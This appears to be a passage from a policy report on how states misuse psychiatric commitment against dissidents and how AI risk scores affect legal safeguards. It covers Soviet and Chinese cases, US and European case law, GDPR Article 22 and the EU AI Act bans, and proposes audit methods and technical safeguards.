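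Counting psychiatric examinations also reveals cases that counting treatment orders would miss. Prosecutors charged Sergei Kuznetsov, an independent Soviet journalist, with slander in 1988 for criticising the local police and KGB. Psychiatrists examined him in his home city and again at the Serbsky Institute in Moscow, then found him fit to stand trial. He would not appear in a count of people ordered into treatment, although the institute had held him for more than a month.

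When numbers are small, chance can also look like misuse. In a region with 100 political defendants a year and a true treatment-order rate of 1%, there is about an 8% chance of three or more orders in a year. Among 80 such regions, about six would reach three by luck alone, and a campaigner who looked only at those six would see a pattern. Campaigners may also hear about some prosecutions only because the defendant was sent to hospital, which makes the rate among political defendants look too high.

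These refinements hardly matter for the Soviet Union, where about a third of political prisoners were in psychiatric hospitals, according to *Political abuse of psychiatry*. Severe mental illness is far too rare to explain that share, unless the illness had led most of those people into politics.

Where police commit people without a trial, as in China, there may be no list of defendants to compare, but auditors could look at admission dates instead. If a hospital normally receives ten patients a week from the police but receives forty in the week before a Party congress, a rise in illness is an unlikely cause. Extra police on the streets might find more people in distress, so auditors should check whether admissions of petitioners rose more than other admissions.

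### Warning signs

None of the signs below proves political misuse by itself. The six signs about patients come from psychiatric cases, and the three about software are based on evidence from immigration detention, military dismissals and criminal sentencing.

| Warning sign | Supporting case | Innocent explanation | Record that would help settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police started the referral | Police arranged most of the Chinese commitments that Mou and Gardner checked | Police are often the first to reach someone in crisis | Emergency call log and officers' messages from before the referral |
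| Nobody evaluated the patient | A Soviet doctor signed Sobolev's hospital order without seeing him | The case was urgent, or staff lost the form | Dated examination notes and the hospital's entry log |
| Doctors cite opinions as symptoms | Song Zaimin's hospital recorded his criticism of the Communist Party | Real delusions can concern politics | A recording or full notes of the interview |
| Officials hold appeals against the patient | Russian prisoners risk this when they dispute an expert's opinion | Some paranoid patients do complain constantly | The appeals, and officials' replies to each point |
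| The patient is admitted repeatedly | Hospitals admitted Sobolev three times for dissent, for a total of 18 months | Severe illness often returns | Admission dates beside clinic notes and political events |
| Detention has no end date | Xing Shiku was still in a Chinese hospital after about 15 years | Doctors cannot know when someone will recover | Notes of each review, including its length and the evidence |
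| The software's threshold or options change without explanation | US immigration officials removed the option to recommend release | Developers corrected a badly calibrated score | Version history, test results and the name of the approving official |
| Police data appear among the inputs | The Turkish navy drew on data from dozens of public bodies to score officers | Police contact can help predict real emergencies | Full list of inputs, and results with and without the police data |
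| Developers keep the validation secret | The company behind COMPAS withheld its method from Eric Loomis | The company is protecting trade secrets or patients' privacy | An outside test of accuracy for critics and for other people |

These signs differ in strength. An open-ended detention is weak evidence of a political motive, because Germany also holds some forensic patients without an end date. A missing evaluation is stronger evidence that officials broke the rules, but tired or careless staff can skip one too. A file that lists criticism of the government as the only symptom is harder to explain innocently, but an auditor should still ask whether the doctor saw other symptoms and didn't record them.

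Several signs of misuse in one file may share a single cause, so they aren't always independent evidence. Severe bipolar disorder, for example, could explain a man's repeated admissions, frequent police contact and habit of appealing. Auditors would learn more by comparing his file with those of similar patients from the same ward who had never criticised anyone in power.

Motive is the hardest thing to establish from medical records, but insiders have sometimes supplied evidence of it. At the World Psychiatric Association's 1989 congress, Semyon Gluzman cited a KGB colonel named Karpovich, who had admitted in the Soviet magazine Ogonyok to taking part in the psychiatric detention of sane dissidents.

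### What AI could do for auditors

The 1989 delegation needed three teams to examine 27 people. A language model could read thousands of files and extract who made each referral, when a doctor first saw the patient and which symptoms the doctor recorded. It could also look for identical passages in different patients' reports, which might show that doctors had copied a diagnosis. Researchers have already used a language model to find negative wording in emergency psychiatric notes, so a search for political wording seems feasible.

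Most of the flagged files would probably be false alarms. Suppose 50 of 10,000 commitments are political, and a model has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. It would flag 45 of the political cases and about 498 others, so only about 8% of its flags would be right. The model would still be useful to auditors, because they could find nearly all the political cases by reading 543 files instead of 10,000, and a false alarm would only add some reading time.

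AI could also help test whether a patient was committed because of their politics. A model could remove references to protests, petitions and political opinions from a set of files, and independent psychiatrists could then judge whether the remaining symptoms justified commitment. They would have to judge ordinary patients' files in the same way, without knowing which were which. The method would fail for some people who really were ill, because removing the political content could also remove a symptom, such as a man's belief that the president controls his thoughts.

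Police could use a search that finds mistreated critics to compile a list of critics. Auditors therefore need to protect their results as carefully as the original records. In August 1989 unknown people raided a Moscow flat belonging to the Independent Psychiatric Association, a new group that re-examined former patients. They left the valuables, ransacked the files and took drafts the group was preparing for the world congress. The law library that holds the American delegation's papers still forbids researchers to name the people the delegation interviewed.

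A model cannot analyse files that the authorities have sealed, such as those of Russia's psychiatric prisoners. Auditors there could analyse only the cases that lawyers, relatives or courts had made public, and officials may be most determined to hide the worst ones. Auditors also need the software's training records and past versions. Without these, they may be able to test how the program scores invented patients today, but not whether it was once trained on political commitments or used a different threshold.

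Sometimes the file may never contain the fact that shows political misuse. Sobolev was diagnosed with a "depressive-paranoid syndrome", and the Party secretary's phone call became public only because a reporter interviewed the officials involved.

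## Which safeguards hold, and what does AI do to them?

The officials who had Sobolev committed ignored the rules. Newer safeguards come from laws on commitment, personal data and AI. The safeguards that have freed people usually relied on a court or an inspector from outside the hospital. AI tends to weaken these safeguards, mainly because a risk score can supply the evidence of danger that the law requires, and a patient's lawyer can rarely test the score.

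### Illness, danger and proof

Florida committed Kenneth Donaldson to a state hospital in January 1957 and kept him there for nearly 15 years. He repeatedly asked to leave, and nobody showed that he had ever been dangerous. In *O'Connor v. Donaldson* (1975), the US Supreme Court held that a state cannot confine "without more" a person who is not dangerous and can live safely outside, alone or with help from willing relatives or friends. The court also rejected "mere public intolerance or animosity" as a reason to lock someone up, which is the part of the ruling most useful to dissidents (quoted in Today in Civil Liberties History).

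The words "without more" leave a gap, because the US Supreme Court did not decide whether a state could confine such a person to treat them. The court also held that the hospital's superintendent would owe damages only if he knew or should have known that he was violating Donaldson's rights, or had acted with malice. A superintendent with a printed "high risk" score would find it easier to claim good faith. A model trained on hospital records might have rated Donaldson high risk because he had spent so long in hospital.

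Four years later, in *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the US Supreme Court considered how strong the evidence for commitment must be. Frank Addington, whose mother had asked Texas to commit him indefinitely, argued for the criminal standard, proof beyond reasonable doubt. The court instead required "clear and convincing" evidence, a lower standard than the criminal one but higher than the ordinary civil standard, under which a fact need only be more likely than not.

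A high standard of proof protects patients less than it seems to when the hospital only has to prove a probability. Suppose a well-calibrated tool gives a patient a 36% chance of becoming violent. If the law requires proof that the patient will be violent, the hospital cannot meet even the ordinary civil standard of "more likely than not". If the law requires proof only of a substantial risk, the hospital can prove the 36% convincingly. The judge must then decide whether 36% is substantial, and *Addington* sets no threshold for that. A precise percentage may therefore help the patient if the judge requires a high figure, but help the hospital if the judge has no figure in mind.

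People committed through the criminal courts get less protection. *Jones v. United States* (1983) concerned a man who had tried to steal a jacket. The US Supreme Court allowed people acquitted by reason of insanity to be committed indefinitely on the ordinary civil standard of proof, partly because a proven crime "certainly indicates dangerousness". Soviet courts treated distributing leaflets as evidence of dangerousness in much the same way, although criticising the government is not a crime in the United States.

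The leading European ruling, the European Court of Human Rights' *Winterwerp v. the Netherlands*, also dates from 1979. A Dutch mayor had Frits Winterwerp confined in 1968, and courts then renewed his detention every year based on reports from the doctor treating him. Winterwerp complained that no court had heard him or told him of its orders, and that he had no lawyer and no chance to dispute the medical reports. The European court accepted that he had been ill enough to detain but found that the procedure had violated his rights. The Netherlands later reformed its law, according to the Council of Europe's *Winterwerp v. the Netherlands*.

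The judgment set three conditions for detention outside emergencies, which the Global Health and Human Rights Database quotes:

- Objective medical expertise must reliably show a true mental disorder.
- The disorder must be of a kind or degree that warrants confinement.
- Detention remains valid only while the disorder persists.

The judges added that a state cannot detain people simply because their views or behaviour depart from society's norms.

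A risk score alone satisfies none of these conditions. The Danish model estimates whether officials will commit a patient, which is not a diagnosis, and a list of past offences cannot show that a disorder persists today. A judge who follows *Winterwerp* should therefore insist on a recent examination whatever the score. A problem remains if the doctor saw the score before examining the patient.

Some lawyers think these rulings permit too much. The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) provides that a disability shall "in no case" justify taking away someone's liberty. The committee that monitors the convention takes this to forbid commitment even if the person seems dangerous, since the state does not detain people without a diagnosis on similar predictions of danger. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors a different treaty, still accepts commitment as a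 last resort to prevent serious harm. In the master's thesis *Healing or Jailing?*, Chiera (2024) sees a fundamental contradiction between the disability convention and the European Convention on Human Rights, which lets states confine people of "unsound mind".

A complete ban on involuntary commitment would leave commitment scores without a purpose. But nobody could then hold a man in acute psychosis who had stopped eating, and the police could hold a psychotic man who threatened his neighbour only if he had committed a crime. Some of these people would go to prison or get no help. Most governments have not accepted the committee's reading. China and Russia have ratified the convention and still commit people.

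### Lawyers, doctors, deadlines and inspectors

Winterwerp's case shows that a yearly court order does little to protect a patient who has no lawyer. A lawyer can demand the hospital's evidence, call another expert and appeal. Gustl Mollath's lawyers eventually won in Germany's constitutional court. AI could help lawyers, because a language model can read a thousand-page file overnight and might notice, for example, that an expert's forecast had hardened within a few months, as it did in Mollath's case. But if the hospital's evidence is a score, the lawyer also needs to know what went into it.

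A second opinion protects the patient only if the second doctor is independent. Chinese police chose the psychiatrist who overruled Mr Li's doctors. Software can remove that independence without anyone intending it. If two doctors each have a 10% chance of wrongly finding a patient dangerous, and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong 1% of the time. If both follow the same score, and it is wrong 10% of the time, both will be wrong 10% of the time, so the second opinion adds no protection. Hospitals could prevent this by hiding the score from the second doctor until they have written their opinion.

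Time limits, such as Italy's seven-day orders, force a hospital to justify the detention again. They fail when renewal is a formality, as it was for Winterwerp. A program could rescore every patient each night, which might reveal improvement sooner. Automatic rescoring could also make renewal effortless, and a tool built mainly on past offences will produce nearly the same score every time.

Outside inspectors can see even patients who have no lawyer. The European Committee for the Prevention of Torture, a Council of Europe body, can visit psychiatric hospitals and interview patients in private. The Soviet authorities discharged 17 people on the American delegation's list before or during its 1989 visit, so the prospect of inspection can free people. Inspectors today would also need access to the hospital's software, including old settings, and a team member who understands them.

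### Confidentiality and automated decisions

Medical confidentiality stops psychiatrists from passing patients' secrets to the police, but most legal systems allow exceptions for serious danger. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person may have to take steps to protect that person. That exception concerns a single patient and threat, whereas the Chinese register and Russia's 2025 reporting duty cover whole categories of patients, often without any specific threat. AI makes such bulk data more useful to police, and it may also infer illness from phone records or social media posts, which medical confidentiality does not cover.

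Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects, as commitment does. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that national law authorises with safeguards, with stricter limits for sensitive data such as health and political opinions. But a psychiatrist normally signs a commitment, and if that psychiatrist has genuinely considered the case, the decision is not solely automated and the right does not apply.

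The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German company, sells scores that estimate how likely people are to repay a loan. It argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, decided who got the loan. The court ruled that producing the score could be an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (2025) apply similar reasoning to social scores that one organisation produces and another uses.

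A hospital that bought a danger score and detained almost everyone the score flagged might fall under the same rule. Its patients could then demand that a person reconsider the decision. The hospital would reply that its doctors agreed with the score because it was right. Comparing the doctors' decisions before and after they saw the score would help settle this, but only if the hospital had kept records of both.

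Britain loosened its version of this rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations can now take significant decisions by computer on most ordinary legal grounds if they tell the people affected and let them object, get a human to intervene and contest the result. The older, stricter limits largely remain for sensitive data, so they would still apply to a score based on psychiatric notes but might not apply to one based on unemployment, arrests and calls to the council. Because British law still requires doctors or a court for most detentions, the change matters more for earlier decisions, such as whom to visit or refer for assessment.

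The EU may also change its own rule. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026), a proposal to amend the GDPR was still pending on 1 July 2026 after disagreement had delayed a vote. The European Commission's original version would have reworded Article 22.

### Does the EU ban cover psychiatric danger?

The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI. The original bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. One of them, Article 5(1)(d), forbids using AI to assess or predict the risk that someone will commit a criminal offence, if the assessment is based solely on profiling or on the person's traits and characteristics. This ban looks as if it might stop a government from committing people on the basis of a forecast.

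Whether the ban covers a forecast made for civil commitment depends mostly on two words, "criminal" and "solely". Suicide is not a crime in EU countries, so a tool that predicts danger to self is outside the ban. The Danish model predicts involuntary admission, which is not a crime either. Violence against others usually is a crime, but a hospital would argue that it was assessing a need for care. The European Commission partly supports that argument by describing the ban as focusing "specifically and exclusively" on criminal offences.

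The ban also does not apply if the assessment includes something real, substantial and meaningful besides profiling. A thorough psychiatric examination would probably be enough. A five-minute interview to confirm a score should not be, but a court would have to establish that this had happened.

| Hypothetical tool | Does the ban apply? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Police rate residents' risk of assault from age, address and diagnosis | Probably | It predicts a crime, and nobody has done anything |
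| A hospital predicts which patients will attack others, and a psychiatrist examines those flagged | Probably not | The examination adds substantial evidence |
| A hospital predicts suicide or involuntary admission | No | Neither is a criminal offence |
| A forensic hospital estimates reoffending by a patient who has attacked someone | No | The assessment starts from verifiable facts about a crime |
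| Police predict who will break minor public-order rules outside a government office | Probably not | The ban excludes administrative offences |

The case for applying the ban is strongest in the first row. Calling the next step "care" should not exempt the police, because the ban covers the prediction, however they use it. In the last row, EU judges can treat an offence that national law calls "administrative" as criminal if the penalty is severe enough, but a person taken to hospital may have received no penalty at all.

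The ban on social scoring in Article 5(1)(c) might protect dissidents better. It covers AI that evaluates people over time based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the result leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to harm in an unrelated setting. The European Commission gives the example of an agency that scores families on parents' mental health, unemployment and social behaviour, then takes children away over missed doctors' appointments or traffic fines. A score that combined psychiatric history with letters of complaint and led to commitment would closely resemble this example.

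The social-scoring ban can apply even if no one predicts a crime. The score must play a sufficiently important part in causing the harm, but it need not be the only cause, so a doctor's signature would not automatically put the system outside the ban. Police can still score people on relevant data to prevent or investigate crimes, as long as they treat those people in a justified and proportionate way. A government would probably claim that exception, and a court would then have to decide whether letters to the mayor are relevant to violence.

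Both bans carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes supervision as highly fragmented because each country designates its own authorities. Each country also decides how far the fines apply to its public bodies, which would be the ones to commit a dissident.

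### High-risk duties

Tools that the bans don't cover may still count as high-risk, in which case their developers and users will have duties on data quality, documentation, logging and human oversight, including steps against automation bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's list, such as policing and courts, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including some medical devices.

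Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. A ministry might argue that lowering a threshold is not a change of design. The original Act gave public authorities' older systems until August 2030 to comply.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) show how unevenly the duties would apply to commitment. The guidelines were open for consultation until June 2026. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) notes that even the final version will not be binding, but that regulators are likely to use it as a benchmark.

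Under the draft, a police tool that assesses whether a named person will offend or reoffend is high-risk, but one used for administrative work is not, at least under the policing heading. In many countries, taking someone to hospital under civil mental health law is administrative, so a tool police use for this might not be high-risk under that heading. A lawyer could counter that the Act's definition of law enforcement also includes preventing threats to public security.

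In court, whether software counts as high-risk may depend on who hired the psychiatrist using it. A court-appointed expert can count as acting for the judge, but an expert hired by one party does not, so software designed to help the court's expert interpret the facts may be high-risk. The hospital psychiatrist who asks for the commitment seems closer to a party, so software that makes the same forecast for the hospital could be exempt from the high-risk duties. In countries where a mayor or hospital director orders the commitment, there may be no judicial authority at that stage.

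The draft is stricter in other ways. Software that decides whether an emergency call needs police or medical help is on the high-risk list, which would cover a real version of the crisis hotline that Adam and colleagues tested. A developer also cannot avoid the high-risk classification simply by requiring a human to approve the result, which makes it harder to escape than Article 22.

But the European Commission would exempt software that only collects and sorts old convictions and probation reports into a case file, because it treats this as preparation. If the same exemption covered psychiatric files, it would miss one of the easiest ways to influence an evaluator. A program could sway the evaluator without calculating any risk, by putting ten complaints to the governor on the first page and the patient's steady job on page 80.

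The Act also covers only AI. The Dutch legal article *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening* reports that Dutch inspectors judged that OxRec, a formula with 14 inputs, met the legal definition of AI. A paper checklist does not, and a spreadsheet with points chosen by hand, like the Turkish FETÖ-Meter, probably would not either.

### National security

The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis of the crime-prediction ban, points out that an intelligence service could therefore use a system that the police could not. The Commission's guidelines on the bans do not explain the boundary between law enforcement and national security.

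The word "exclusively" matters because a developer that sells the same system to police and intelligence agencies has to comply with the Act. The intelligence agency, as a user, still has no duties under it. A government that wanted to avoid the Act could have its intelligence service score critics and then pass a list of names, without the scores, to local police. The officers and doctors who received the list might not know that software had chosen the names.

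The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI has a similar exemption. Countries that join need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although these must still respect international human rights law and democratic institutions. That condition helps only if an independent court can examine what the security service did. Governments have a real reason for secrecy, since publishing how they detect terrorists would help terrorists evade them. But Soviet and Chinese officials also described their critics as threats to the state.

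### Technical and organisational measures

Hospitals and police forces can also limit misuse in how they design and run their systems. A Dutch case shows why outside validation matters even when nobody has a political motive. The Dutch probation service had used the OxRec algorithm since 2018, a minister told parliament in *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (2026). *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (NL Times, 2026) reports that the service used it about 44,000 times a year to advise judges and prosecutors.

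In February 2026 the justice inspectorate found that the OxRec software contained swapped formulas and had never predicted risk accurately. Roughly a quarter of its risk ratings were wrong, according to Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026). Researchers had warned the justice ministry in 2020 about a different problem, the tool's use of postcodes (DutchNews.nl, 2026). The probation service has stopped using OxRec. A year before the report, the European Commission's guidelines had cited it as an example of the opportunities such systems offer.

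A basic error survived for eight years in a country with free newspapers and independent courts. A test by outsiders on local records would probably have found it early. Such tests take time and money, and patients may miss out on a useful tool while they wait. For commitment, the test should also check predictions against an outcome such as violence instead of past commitments, which may be biased. Testing for political bias is harder, since few flagged patients will be critics. If a tool is right about 36% of the people it flags, there is still an 11% chance that it will be wrong about everyone in a group of five (0.64⁵).

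**Keeping police and hospital data apart** would stop a model from learning that people whom the police dislike end up in hospital. In the Danish model, the word "police" was only one of many modest predictors, so removing it would probably reduce accuracy only slightly. The greater risk is to safety in individual cases. A nurse visiting a patient at home should know if he threatened the last visitor with a knife, and police answering a call should know if the caller is suicidal. Hospitals could allow disclosure for a specific, serious threat and record who asked and why. This would still be slower than a shared database, and the delay could occasionally be fatal.

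**Barring political and complaint data** from the model is worth doing but easy to get around through proxies. It also has a drawback for public safety, since a unit such as Britain's Fixated Threat Assessment Centre can hardly ignore hundreds of letters to a politician. Members of the Dutch lower house raised a similar objection after the OxRec report, asking whether removing proven risk factors would make predictions less accurate (Tweede Kamer, 2026).

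To check whether a model over-flags critics, an auditor has to know who the critics are. The 2026 amendment to the EU's AI Act allows organisations to process sensitive data, including political opinions, to detect and correct bias, but only if other data would not do. They must strictly control access to the data and delete it afterwards. This is a sensible compromise in a country with a trustworthy auditor, but elsewhere the police could use the auditor's file to identify critics.

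**Logging threshold changes** is among the least burdensome measures. If a hospital lowered its threshold, the log would record who approved the change, why, and how many more people it affected. Logging interferes little with care, though requiring outside approval could delay fixing a threshold that was too high and missed suicidal patients. The log should go to someone outside the institution, since officials who can secretly change a threshold may also be able to alter the log.

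**Expiry dates on flags** would stop an old prediction from staying on someone's record for life. The Danish model forecasts the next 180 days, so its flag has no clear meaning after that. Deleting the flag then would fit the *Winterwerp* condition that a disorder must persist. Staff might lose a useful warning about a patient who relapses after seven months, but they could keep the medical history and calculate a new score. A permanent rating, such as the Chinese register's record of a patient's worst behaviour, gives staff less reason to reassess the patient.

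**Disclosure to the patient's lawyer** should cover the data used, the threshold, the software version and the tool's error rates for similar people. The Wisconsin court in *Loomis* accepted much less. Full disclosure could put others at risk, because the file may reveal that a sister or neighbour called for help. A judge could let the lawyer see such details but withhold them from the patient, though the patient would then find it harder to correct a lie. Companies would also lose some secrecy, and hearings would take longer, leaving psychiatrists less time for other patients. Disclosure to the public is a weaker substitute. The Algorithm Register's *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)* (2026), an entry in a Dutch government database, still had an empty impact assessment field four days after the inspectorate's report.

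**Using scores only to offer help**, much as the Danish researchers suggest, would reduce the harm of false alarms the most. Doctors could still commit a dangerous patient after an ordinary examination, but they could not cite the score as evidence. The drawback is that doctors could not use a correct warning to justify commitment when the examination was inconclusive, so some patients who refused help would hurt themselves or someone else.

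Even this rule needs limits, because an offer from the authorities can feel like an order. In Pingqiao, refusing follow-up can make a registered patient a priority case. A voluntary offer would come from a clinician and stay out of police files, and declining it would not affect the patient's later scores.

### When the state controls the enforcers

Each of these safeguards depends on someone who can make the government stop. In China, hospitals have often skipped the examination that the 2013 law requires. A victim can sue, but the judge answers to the same Party as the police. A doctor who objects can lose their job, and editors who depend on official permission are unlikely to report either case.

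Governments can also leave the treaties that restrain them. Russia stopped being a party to the European Convention on Human Rights in September 2022, so the European Court can no longer apply the *Winterwerp* conditions to people Russia has committed since then. In September 2025 Russia passed a law to withdraw from the convention that gives Council of Europe inspectors access to Russian prisons and hospitals. The AI Act offers little protection outside the EU. According to *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended text, the Act applies to developers when they place systems on the market or put them into service in the EU. A European company that built a tool solely for a police force outside the EU could therefore fall outside the Act.

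Technical measures are even easier to reverse, because the state that would misuse the software may also own the server. A ministry could restore a deleted field in minutes, switch off the log, or issue a memo replacing the rule about offering help. Separate databases would slow it down a little more, although the Turkish navy got other agencies' data by asking in writing.

Data that a health service has deleted, or never collected, are harder for a later government to misuse because officials would have to gather them first. Limits on registers and flags are therefore most useful when set before a government turns repressive. But these limits require a well-meaning health service to give up records that might help some of its patients, to guard against a government that may never come to power.
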